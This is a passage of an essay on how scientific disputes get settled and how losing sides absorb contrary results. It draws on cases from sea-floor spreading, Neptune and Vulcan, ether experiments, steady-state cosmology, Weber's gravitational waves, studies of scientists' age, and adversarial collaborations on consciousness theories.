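In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out a consequence that people could test. Molten rock at a ridge becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. A spreading floor should therefore carry stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions, with the same pattern on both sides of the ridge. If the floor moves at a steady speed, then

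distance of a stripe's edge from the ridge = speed × time since that reversal.

A floor that did not move gave no reason to expect either the symmetry or the match with the dates of reversals.

In 1965 the research ship *Eltanin* towed a magnetometer, an instrument that measures magnetic fields, across the ridge between New Zealand and Chile. Pitman and Heirtzler (1966) published four of the resulting magnetic profiles in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*. One, Eltanin-19, looked almost the same when they reversed it, out to about 500 kilometres from the ridge. Even bumps of about a thousandth of the Earth's field appeared on both sides. According to the geophysicist Alberto Malinverno, the symmetry in earlier work had been clear only to about 100 kilometres.

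Volcanic rocks on land had already given dates for the magnetic reversals of the past 3.4 million years. A spreading speed of 4.5 centimetres a year on each side of the ridge fitted all of these dates. At that speed, the most recent reversal, 0.7 million years ago, should have left a boundary about 31 kilometres from the ridge, and the oldest dated reversal should have left one about 150 kilometres away.

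Further out, Pitman and Heirtzler had no dates to compare with. They chose the widths of the older stripes to fit the profile, which partly explains the good fit there but not the symmetry. They then used those widths to infer reversals back to 10 million years ago. They also had to make the central stripe twice as magnetic as the others and could not explain why.

They tested the inferred reversals on the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, where the sea floor seemed to spread at only about 1 centimetre a year. They compressed the pattern by a factor of 4.5 and compared it with measurements there. The match was generally good, and better on the eastern side.

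Sediment cores from the sea bed provided another check. Neil Opdyke's team presented them at a 1966 symposium in New York, attended by about 100 earth scientists according to Science News' *A WWII submarine-hunting device helped prove the theory of plate tectonics*. According to Eos, the layers recorded the same sequence of magnetic reversals, from top to bottom, as the volcanic rocks. This supported the reversal dates, an auxiliary assumption of the argument from the stripes, but did not show that the sea floor moves.

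Some of Pitman's colleagues at Columbia's Lamont observatory reacted badly to the profile, but most were impressed. Most earth scientists accepted sea-floor spreading within the next few years. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, never did. He had argued since the 1920s that the Earth's rock is too strong for continents to drift, and he still believed this when he died in 1989. Jeffreys was one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, so he almost certainly understood how evidence should change a person's mind. He seems to have trusted his calculations about rock more than an interpretation of magnetic stripes.

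### How well did each case meet the conditions?

| Condition | DNA | Parity | Sea floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted instrument | Partly: new, but tested on known DNA | Mostly: new combination of known methods | Yes for the magnetometer, less so for the reversal dates |
| Difference larger than the error | Yes | Yes | Probably, though a fixed floor predicted no particular pattern |
| Losing prediction hard to change | Mostly: paired helices were a way out | Yes | No: opponents could leave the stripes unexplained |
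| Independent check soon | Partly: the main ones came earlier or years later | Yes, at the same time | Yes, within a year |
| Few reputations at stake | Yes | Mostly | No |

Parity comes closest to meeting all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Discovery of Parity Nonconservation* points out that the experiments decided between two classes of theory, those that conserve parity and those that do not. A physicist could not keep parity for the weak force by adjusting a detail of one theory, because equal numbers of electrons in both directions followed from the symmetry itself.

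Pauli had something to lose, because years earlier he had dismissed a theory by Hermann Weyl for not conserving parity. But he could admit that he was wrong about the weak force and still believe in parity conservation for the other forces. After conceding, he said that the real problem was now why the strong force is symmetric. Jeffreys could not concede only part of his position, because accepting that the sea floor moves meant giving up an argument he had made for four decades.

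The field converged even though Jeffreys refused to concede, just as the Academy had accepted a flattened Earth despite Jacques Cassini's refusal. Perhaps reputations mainly affect whether the leading opponents concede, while the other conditions affect whether everyone else is convinced. Two cases are weak evidence for this, but it would explain why a field can settle a question quickly without convincing its most committed members.

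The condition that people trust the instrument may also be too simple. *Experiment in Physics* describes the philosopher Samuel Schindler's argument that researchers could not properly separate the magnetic stripes from noise until they had a theory of the sea floor and the Earth's field. People could agree that the magnetometer worked and still disagree about whether it had detected a real pattern.

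### How much was settled beforehand?

An experiment can seem to end a dispute that was already nearly over. By the time of the DNA experiment, two other results supported the same conclusion. In 1956 Cyrus Levinthal followed radioactive phosphorus from one generation of viruses to the next and concluded that Watson and Crick's model explained the results most easily. In 1957 Herbert Taylor used a radioactive tracer to show that the chromosomes of seedlings divide semi-conservatively. Holmes calls Taylor's evidence impressive but notes that it did not extend to single molecules.

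Still, by Davis's account, only an enthusiastic minority fully accepted the double helix in 1954, and Holmes argues that Meselson and Stahl's result did much to turn a fragile model into a robust one. Their experiment probably sped up a shift toward acceptance that had already begun.

Holmes also warns that a successful experiment makes the events before it look like steps towards an inevitable result. Meselson remembered two years of failed attempts. The clean bands depended partly on luck, because the researchers were unknowingly breaking the long DNA molecules into fragments with their pipettes, and unbroken DNA would not have separated so neatly. With messier bands, the hypothesis would still have been true, but confirming it might have taken another experiment.

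The dispute over the sea floor was also partly settled in advance. Vine wrote that the magnetism of old rocks had revived the argument over drift in the previous decade, and that Hess's idea had made drift seem possible again to many people. In 1965, Vine and the geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had already matched magnetic stripes on another ridge to dated reversals. Eltanin-19 was a much clearer example of something many earth scientists were ready to take seriously.

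Parity is the best evidence that an experiment can overturn experts' expectations, because several experts had put theirs on record. According to Franklin, evidence against parity conservation had already appeared around 1930, but nobody realised it at the time, including Richard Cox and his student Carl Chase, who found it. They scattered electrons from a radioactive source twice in succession and detected more of them in one direction than in its mirror image. Cox's Geiger counters were unreliable, and some of his runs showed no difference. Chase replaced the counters with another kind of detector and then saw the effect in almost every reading. Without a rival theory to explain the difference, it remained a minor puzzle about electrons for more than twenty years.

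### Are these just the famous successes?

All three experiments are famous because they worked, so naturally they share helpful features. The five conditions would be more convincing if disputes that lacked them lasted longer, and some did. In the 1930s, experiments on double scattering disagreed with a prediction from Paul Dirac's theory of the electron. *Experiment in Physics* recounts that physicists needed more than a decade to find that a background effect was hiding the predicted one. Anyone who had accepted the first results as decisive would have wrongly rejected Dirac's theory. Later, experimenters looking for a "fifth force", a proposed correction to Newton's law of gravity, got conflicting results and needed many repetitions before they agreed that it did not exist. In both cases the problem was in the measurements, as the first two conditions would suggest.

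Another case fits less well. After parity failed, physicists hoped that nature would at least stay the same if one swapped both left with right and particles with antiparticles. In 1964 a group at Princeton saw a decay that this combined symmetry forbids. Physicists came up with at least ten ways to save the symmetry or otherwise explain the decay, including an unseen extra particle and a "shadow" universe that interacts with this one only through the weak force. By the end of 1967 they had tested all ten and found none that worked. The condition about changing the losing prediction is therefore too strict. Opponents can have many ways to explain a result without prolonging the dispute much, as long as others can test those explanations quickly. Cairns's paired helices were another example of this.

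A dispute can also end quickly in favour of the wrong theory. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of atoms through a magnetic field, and physicists took the result to refute one theory and confirm its rival. Physicists still accept the refutation, but they now explain the result by the electron's spin, which nobody proposed until 1925.

These comparisons are still a poor test, because philosophers and historians chose the slow cases to illustrate their own points, and it is easy to find a missing condition after learning that a dispute lasted a long time. A fairer test would start with experiments that researchers called crucial before seeing the results. Someone who did not know how the disputes ended would use documents from the time to judge whether the conditions were met, before checking how long each dispute lasted.

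## How have losing sides absorbed contrary results?

Jacques Cassini blamed the Lapland result on Maupertuis's sector, and Harold Jeffreys still held that the continents were fixed despite the stripes on the sea floor. Other scientists have blamed an unseen cause, altered their theory, run an experiment of their own or rebuilt the theory around the new data. Some of them turned out to be right. How quickly others can check a losing side's change depends partly on what it changed.

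### An unseen planet, twice

By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arc-minutes from the position Newton's theory predicted. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the inverse-square law of gravity might fail so far from the Sun. Gillies recounts that Adams and Le Verrier instead attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet. Le Verrier published a position for it on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune, which was not on the chart.

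Any astronomer could have blamed an unseen planet, but Le Verrier also told others where to look, and finding no planet there would have counted against him. He was also lucky, since he had placed the planet 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while Neptune is only 30 times as far. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident.

Le Verrier announced the problem with Mercury in 1859. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited Lescarbault, believed him and calculated an orbit for the new planet, Vulcan. But Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer in Brazil, had been watching the Sun at the same time and saw nothing. Le Verrier later predicted that Vulcan might cross the Sun in March 1877, but nobody saw it. Two American astronomers reported unknown objects near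 the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but their positions disagreed. Photographs from eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no planet.

After each failure, a supporter could propose a smaller Vulcan or a different orbit. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was so tiny that many sizes and orbits could account for it.

In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried altering the law of gravity instead. If the force weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) rather than 1/r², a planet's orbit turns by about 180 × δ degrees each time the planet goes round. Mercury goes round 415 times a century, so Hall could match the observations with δ = 0.00000016:

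415 × 180° × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.012° ≈ 43 arc-seconds.

But the same law would turn the Moon's orbit by about 137 extra arc-seconds per century. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out.

### What makes a rescue good?

In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos tried to give a more definite rule than Duhem's "good sense". He described scientists as working within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a change progressive if it predicts something new and observers then find it. He called a programme degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to results they already know.

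He illustrated the danger with an imaginary physicist who sees a planet stray from its predicted orbit and proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. When astronomers can't find the unseen planet, the physicist supposes that a cloud of dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. Each explanation is possible, but none leads to a discovery.

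Neptune passes this test easily. Vulcan was also a respectable proposal because it made new predictions, though they failed. Lakatos's rule allows Le Verrier's search but counts against anyone who keeps reducing the planet's supposed size after every failed search.

The rule needs a careful definition of "new". Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, so he did not predict it in the ordinary sense. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as new if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Hall chose δ to produce Mercury's 43 arc-seconds, so by Zahar's test that figure does not support his law. Einstein's theory gave the same figure without any number he could adjust to fit it.

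### Shrinking the apparatus

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and brought them back together, which made a pattern of light and dark fringes. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, light should take longer to go out and back along the direction of motion than across it. For arms of length L,

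time along = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²), and time across = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the arms, so the fringes should shift by about 2Lv²/(λc²), where λ is the wavelength. Mirrors folded an 11-metre path into each arm, so at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, the shift should have been 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of that, and probably less than a fortieth.

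George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). This makes the two light travel times equal. The Earth would be about six centimetres shorter in that direction, but nobody could measure the difference with a ruler because the ruler would shrink too.

FitzGerald and Lorentz had a physical reason for proposing the contraction, though Popper used it as an example of a bad excuse. If the forces that hold solids together behave like electrical ones, Maxwell's theory implies that motion should change them. Others could also test the idea. Squeezed glass bends light differently in different directions, so Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 looked for the same effect in transparent materials that the Earth's motion should have squeezed. They found nothing,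 and Lorentz extended his theory so that other changes would cancel the effect. Poincaré had already complained that physicists seemed to have a new hypothesis ready for each failure.

Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that even the original suggestion was testable. If lengths shrink and nothing else changes, light takes 2L/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) to go out and back along any arm. With unequal arms, the difference between the two times is then

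2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)),

which should vary over the year as the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike built such an apparatus and in 1932 reported no variation of the expected size. Shrinking alone was therefore not enough. Moving clocks also had to run slow by the same factor, as Lorentz's later theory implied. In 1938 Herbert Ives and George Stilwell detected this slowing in fast-moving hydrogen atoms. Ives rejected Einstein's relativity and took the result as support for the ether.

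Lorentz admired Einstein's theory of special relativity but believed in the ether until his death in 1928. He could reasonably do so, because the improved ether theory made the same predictions as special relativity about Michelson and Morley's experiment, and no version of that experiment could have changed his mind. Most physicists found Einstein's theory much more convincing because it derived both the shrinking of moving objects and the slowing of moving clocks from two general principles, without an ether.

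### Dayton Miller's ether wind

Other defenders of the ether denied that there was a null result to explain. Dayton Miller, who had worked with Morley, built a much larger interferometer with a path of 32 metres in each arm. The expected ether wind of 30 kilometres a second should have produced a shift of about 1.1 fringes. Miller made more than 100,000 readings on Mount Wilson in California in 1925 and 1926, and reported a shift of about a tenth of a fringe. Because the shift depends on the square of the wind's speed, his result implied an ether wind of roughly 10 kilometres a second, a third of the expected speed.

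Miller was president of the American Physical Society at the time, and this work won him a thousand-dollar prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Einstein wrote in 1925 that relativity would be wrong if others confirmed the result, but he suspected that differences in air temperature had caused it. Miller answered that he was not so simple as to have ignored temperature. He had tested its effect with electric heaters and insulated the light path.

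Several other groups looked for the wind and found nothing, including one that took an interferometer up in a balloon and then up a Swiss mountain. In 1930 Georg Joos in Jena put an upper limit of 1.5 kilometres a second on its speed. Miller replied that thick walls and metal cases had screened these instruments from the wind, while his stood in a thin-walled hut on a mountain top. This was hard to test, because a case that keeps out the supposed wind also keeps out changes in temperature. But Oliver Lodge had found independent evidence against it in the 1890s, when he spun heavy steel discs at high speed and saw that they did not drag along the light passing between them.

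Miller died in 1941 without changing his mind. In 1955 his former student Robert Shankland and three colleagues published a reanalysis of the Mount Wilson readings. They attributed part of the effect to random variation in the readings and the rest to uneven temperatures in the hut. Air bends light slightly less when it is warmer, and over Miller's long path a difference of about a thousandth of a degree between the arms would shift the fringes by a tenth of a fringe. In 2006 the physicist Thomas Roberts argued that the signal was not statistically significant, because Miller's way of averaging had made slow drifts of the apparatus look like an ether wind.

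Supporters of relativity also had to absorb a contrary result, for about thirty years. The philosopher Michael Polanyi noted that most physicists set Miller's evidence aside and trusted that someone would find the mistake. Jacques Cassini did much the same with the Lapland degree. The physicists had better grounds than Cassini, since other experiments had failed to find the ether wind and relativity had succeeded elsewhere. Either side of a dispute can say that someone will find the mistake, and how credible that is depends on the side's other evidence.

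### A universe without a beginning

In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe has always looked much as it does now. In their steady-state theory, new matter appears between the galaxies as they move apart, at roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years. The theory was easy to test, because distant objects, whose light set out long ago, should look like nearby ones.

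In 1955 the Cambridge radio astronomer Martin Ryle announced that his counts of radio sources contradicted the steady-state theory. If sources are spread evenly through unchanging space, the number brighter than S is proportional to S^(−3/2), and in a steady-state universe the number of faint ones should rise more slowly. Ryle reported an exponent of about −3, which implied far too many faint sources. Astronomers in Sydney could not reproduce this, and Ryle's telescope turned out to have often blended several faint sources into one. By 1961 he had better data and an exponent of about −1.8. As in Lapland, the first measurement was right about the direction of the effect but greatly exaggerated its size. The error also gave Hoyle a good reason to distrust Ryle's next measurement.

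In 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwave radiation coming equally from every direction, with a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had calculated in 1948 that a hot early universe would have left radiation at about 5 degrees, whereas in the steady-state theory the universe had never been hot.

Dennis Sciama, who had defended the theory, gave it up within about a year, largely because of counts of quasars. Hoyle said in 1965 that the theory would probably have to be abandoned in its original form, but he soon reconsidered. He pointed out that if stars had made all the universe's helium from hydrogen, the energy released would now be enough to fill space with radiation at about 3 degrees. The match with the observed temperature is less striking than it looks, because temperature depends on the fourth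 root of the energy, so a twofold error in the energy would have changed the temperature by less than a fifth.

Hoyle also needed something to turn starlight into microwaves. He and his colleagues proposed that exploding stars scatter iron needles about a millimetre long, which absorb the light and re-emit it at longer wavelengths. In 1993 he, Geoffrey Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar rebuilt the theory. In their new version, the universe still had no beginning, but it expanded and contracted in cycles of around 50 billion years, with matter appearing in bursts.

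By Lakatos's standard this programme was degenerating. In 1970 cosmologists who assumed a hot early universe calculated that the radiation should be very slightly uneven, with patches of certain preferred sizes. Experiments found the pattern around 2000, and Narlikar and colleagues published a way of fitting it to their own theory in 2003. They could fairly answer that their opponents had also added unseen things, such as dark matter and dark energy, but cosmologists had used a model with dark matter to make fairly definite predictions about the pattern before anyone could measure it. The iron needles mostly explained what people had already seen. Hoyle still rejected the Big Bang when he died in 2001.

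### Was the test done properly?

In all these cases people could more or less agree on what a working instrument was. Agreeing on that became the main problem after 1969, when Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. He had hung aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne in Maryland and near Chicago, and he looked for moments when the cylinders at both sites vibrated at once. These seemed too frequent to be chance. If the waves came from the centre of the Galaxy, as he thought, the Galaxy was turning about a thousand suns' worth of matter into waves every year. At that rate it would use itself up in roughly a hundred million years, a small fraction of its age.

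Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that nobody could tell which without circular reasoning, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the right answer, but the right answer depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and finding that out requires a good detector.

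Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy and checking that the detectors registered them. Collins replied that such a pulse only stands in for a gravitational wave, so someone who thinks real waves behave differently need not accept the check. He also argued that the six experiments were not true copies of Weber's. In his view, the scientists eventually broke the circle through negotiation influenced by their careers and other interests, rather than by applying agreed rules of evidence.

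*Experiment in Physics* sets out Allan Franklin's answer that the physicists had made a reasoned judgement. Weber and his critics had used different computer procedures to pick signals out of the noise, so the critics also ran their own data through Weber's preferred procedure, and still found nothing. In case real signals lasted longer than expected, they searched for long pulses and found none. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. When they tried Weber's procedure on the calibration pulses, it failed to detect them.

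Weber's own analysis had more basic faults. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences. A mix-up over time zones also led him to report coincidences between his detector's data and another group's data that had been recorded four hours apart.

I think that last mistake is the best answer to Collins, though I may be relying on hindsight. Gravitational waves cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, so an analysis that finds matches in data taken four hours apart can find them where there is no common signal.

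 Nobody needed to know whether the waves existed to see this.

Collins was right that no rule sets how many such faults are too many, or how closely a repeat must copy the original. Anyone sufficiently determined can keep disputing a result, as Weber did until he died in 2000. But the lack of a rule doesn't make the judgement arbitrary. Weber's remaining defences implied that other people's data would show signals if analysed correctly, and it didn't. In 2015 much more sensitive detectors finally registered a gravitational wave, thousands of times too weak for Weber's cylinders to detect.

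The regress is a bigger danger when experimenters stop looking for errors as soon as they get an answer they like. *Experiment in Physics* describes how Einstein and Wander de Haas did this when they measured a magnetic property of the electron and got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists thought the quantity important enough to measure repeatedly and settled on a value near 2.

Giacomo Morpurgo's search for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge superficially resembles the Einstein and de Haas case, but he had an outside standard to check his results against, while they had only their own prediction. His apparatus initially gave a continuous spread of charges. After he moved its metal plates further apart, he got only whole-number charges and reported finding no fractional ones. The sociologist Andrew Pickering saw this as adjusting the equipment and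 the theory until they agreed. Franklin's side replies that experiments since the early twentieth century had shown that charge comes in units, so an apparatus that gave a continuous spread was clearly not working.

### How long can the losing side wait?

People in a dispute often can't tell whether an attempt to rescue a theory has failed or just hasn't succeeded yet. Lakatos's test worked within weeks for Neptune, but it took about forty years to show that shrinking alone could not save the ether theory, and about fifty to rule out Vulcan.

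Lakatos knew a case in which the losing side was largely right. In 1815 the English doctor William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine came out at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, and chemists purified their chlorine again and again without changing the figure. Around 1920 Francis Aston showed that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms of weight 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one:

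¾ × 35 + ¼ × 37 = 35.5.

The samples were impure, in a way that ordinary chemistry could not detect. But for most of the nineteenth century, impurity had looked like a bad excuse.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a rule with no time limit is useless as advice. If Prout's supporters could reasonably wait a century, Hoyle could reasonably wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that people may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, but added that journals may refuse to publish their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them. This is a sensible division of labour, since a few stubborn people use few of a field's resources and occasionally turn out to be right. But it leaves editors and funders to decide when to stop supporting the search, and they face the same uncertainty.

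### Do the losers change their minds?

The physicist Max Planck thought that losing sides are rarely persuaded. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up". In an earlier version of this remark, he said that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". Planck himself was an exception. He had long resisted Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of heat in terms of atoms and probability, but in 1900, in his forties, he adopted Boltzmann's methods for his most famous work.

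If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower to accept new theories. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 by looking at when British scientists accepted evolution in the ten years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Among those who accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so, but the minority who still held out were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal that gives the sample as 78 scientists, slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence.

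Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, asked the same question about economic historians. Diamond classified 117 people by whether they had adopted cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. Younger people were more likely to have adopted it, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation.

The acceptance of a moving sea floor fits Planck's claim even less well. In a 1988 study, Peter Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. Those who had adopted the idea by 1963, while most of the field still rejected it, had been working on average 19 years longer than those who had not. Younger scientists converted faster than older ones only after opinion began to shift in 1966. Messeri's explanation was that supporting an unpopular theory can harm a career, and established scientists are better able to take that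 risk. Jeffreys, who never accepted the idea, was not typical of his generation.

These studies all concern theories that won, mostly large ones, and everyday research may be different. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author did so most often, so working with an older scientist evidently doesn't prevent younger researchers from trying new ideas.

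*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, in which Haochuan Cui, James Evans and two colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As their careers went on, the scientists became better at connecting previously separate ideas but less likely to produce "disruptive" work that replaces old ideas with new ones. The work they cited also got older, by about a month for each year of their career. Evans concluded that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

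The data do not support a claim that strong. The study measures disruption by counting later papers. If n₁ of them cite a given paper but not its references, n₂ cite both, and n₃ cite only the references, the paper's score is

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 on the index with only three later papers, which is little evidence of a revolution. Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China has 26.9%, although its scientists are at about the same average career stage. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits. Even a perfect measure of disruption would not show whether older scientists reject good evidence, because someone can accept a rival's result and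 carry on with their own work.

The best evidence for a version of Planck's remark comes from Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields these scientists had worked in with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends until the deaths.

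After the scientists died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. These newcomers' output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, but their output in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the dead scientist's work.

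So a field can change direction after a leading figure dies even if nobody has lost an argument. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and the study doesn't record whether the star had opposed their ideas. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish this everyday research from scientific revolutions, where they think the evidence soon becomes too hard to ignore. They also found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer of them came in, even after the death, in subfields where the star's close collaborators held influential positions.

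## What happens when rivals design the test together?

In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a study together and agree beforehand what each side predicts. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* recommends this as a better way to settle disputes than waiting for someone to retire or die. The details vary, but a full version goes roughly like this:

1. Each side states what its theory predicts, and they look for a measurement on which the predictions differ.
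2. They agree on the methods, and on which results would count as a failure for each theory.
3. A neutral party runs the study, or at least mediates.
4. They register the plan publicly before anyone sees the data.
5. They interpret the results in a joint text if they can agree, and separately if they can't.

Designing the test together lets rivals agree in advance on a test that both sides trust and on predictions that the loser will find hard to change. These are two of the conditions that helped end earlier disputes quickly. Joint design still may not make anyone concede. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said "People don't change their minds" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on his own attempts at working with rivals.

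### A dispute about setting goals

One early attempt worked very well. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people are more committed to a goal they helped set. Latham's experiments suggested that helping made little difference, while Erez's suggested it mattered a lot. According to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, an American society of workplace psychologists, each systematically reviewed the other's studies. A third psychologist, Edwin Locke, mediated, and in 1988 the three published four experiments that Latham and Erez had designed together.

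Most of the conflict came from a difference in procedure. Erez's experimenters assigned a goal curtly, while Latham's gave a reason when they assigned one. People who got a reason were about as committed to the goal as people who had helped choose it, so both sets of earlier results could be right.

Registering a plan would not have uncovered this, because each side could have registered its usual procedure and got its usual result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that a team without opponents may test a poor version of the idea in dispute. But Latham and Erez had an easier problem than most rivals. They wanted to know why two kinds of experiment gave conflicting results, and neither had to give up a large theory to accept the answer.

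### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium took on a harder dispute, about how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. In 2018 its members began planning a test of two leading theories.

Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity, which the theory's supporters call ignition.

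Giulio Tononi and others developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from what experience is like and working out what sort of physical network could produce it. They concluded that the network's parts must influence one another so thoroughly that one cannot treat them as separate. A number called phi measures the degree of this integration. Tononi's side expects phi to be highest in a region towards the back of the brain.

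Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, with Dehaene and Tononi as co-authors. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants watched for a few targets, but the most important analyses used images irrelevant to this task, which made it less likely that the brain activity came from deciding or responding rather than from seeing.

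Scanners tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the two scanner groups, they used a third of the data to refine their methods and the rest for the test.

| | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | Result |
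|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about an image? | The front of the brain carries it | The back carries it, and the front adds nothing | Both carried the type of image, but only the back clearly carried its orientation; the front added nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image stays | Some lasting activity at the back; a burst at the front only when the image appeared |
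| Which areas synchronise? | The front with visual areas, briefly | Visual areas with one another, for as long as the image stays | Neither pattern, on the measure agreed in advance |

The worst failure for the workspace theory was the missing second burst. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pattern, while 25 of the 657 at the back stayed active for as long as the image was shown. The method could evidently detect a second burst, because it found the two-burst pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas. Orientation was also hard to decode from the front. Using the magnetic data, a computer could tell which of three ways a face was pointing only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and even that small advantage may have come from signals leaking in from the back.

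IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. The visual areas synchronised, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than the theory required. IIT passed the duration test, though information about orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

Another measure of synchrony did show brief links between the front of the brain and the visual areas at about the time the workspace theory predicted. But this analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the one both sides had registered.

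The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. That seems fair, since each theory had failed a test its own supporters had agreed to.

### How each side explained its failures

Both sides wrote replies. IIT's supporters said the results backed their overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony partly on a shortage of data, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. The complaint is reasonable, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the problem. IIT's supporters also objected that the analysts had loosened the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. The analysts did this because there were so few electrodes, and they report similar results when using only those that responded to the images. IIT's supporters also suggested that the synchrony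 might occur at lower frequencies. That changes the prediction to fit the data, although others can test the new version.

Lionel Naccache, Dehaene and colleagues defended the workspace theory in their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They stressed that the first burst had appeared on time, even for images that did not matter to the task. They also argued that because every image was clearly visible, the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is true, but both sides had accepted the design. The consortium had chosen visible images so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

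A plan for a related study in monkeys and mice shows how the workspace theory's prediction has changed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) includes Naccache, Tononi and IIT's longtime supporter Christof Koch among its authors. In the *Nature* study, the workspace theory predicted a burst at the start, another at the end, and information held silently in between. In the new plan, a burst at the end "is not a direct prediction", because it should occur only if the subject notices the image disappear. The theory also now predicts active maintenance, instead of a silent period, for as long as the subject is conscious of the image.

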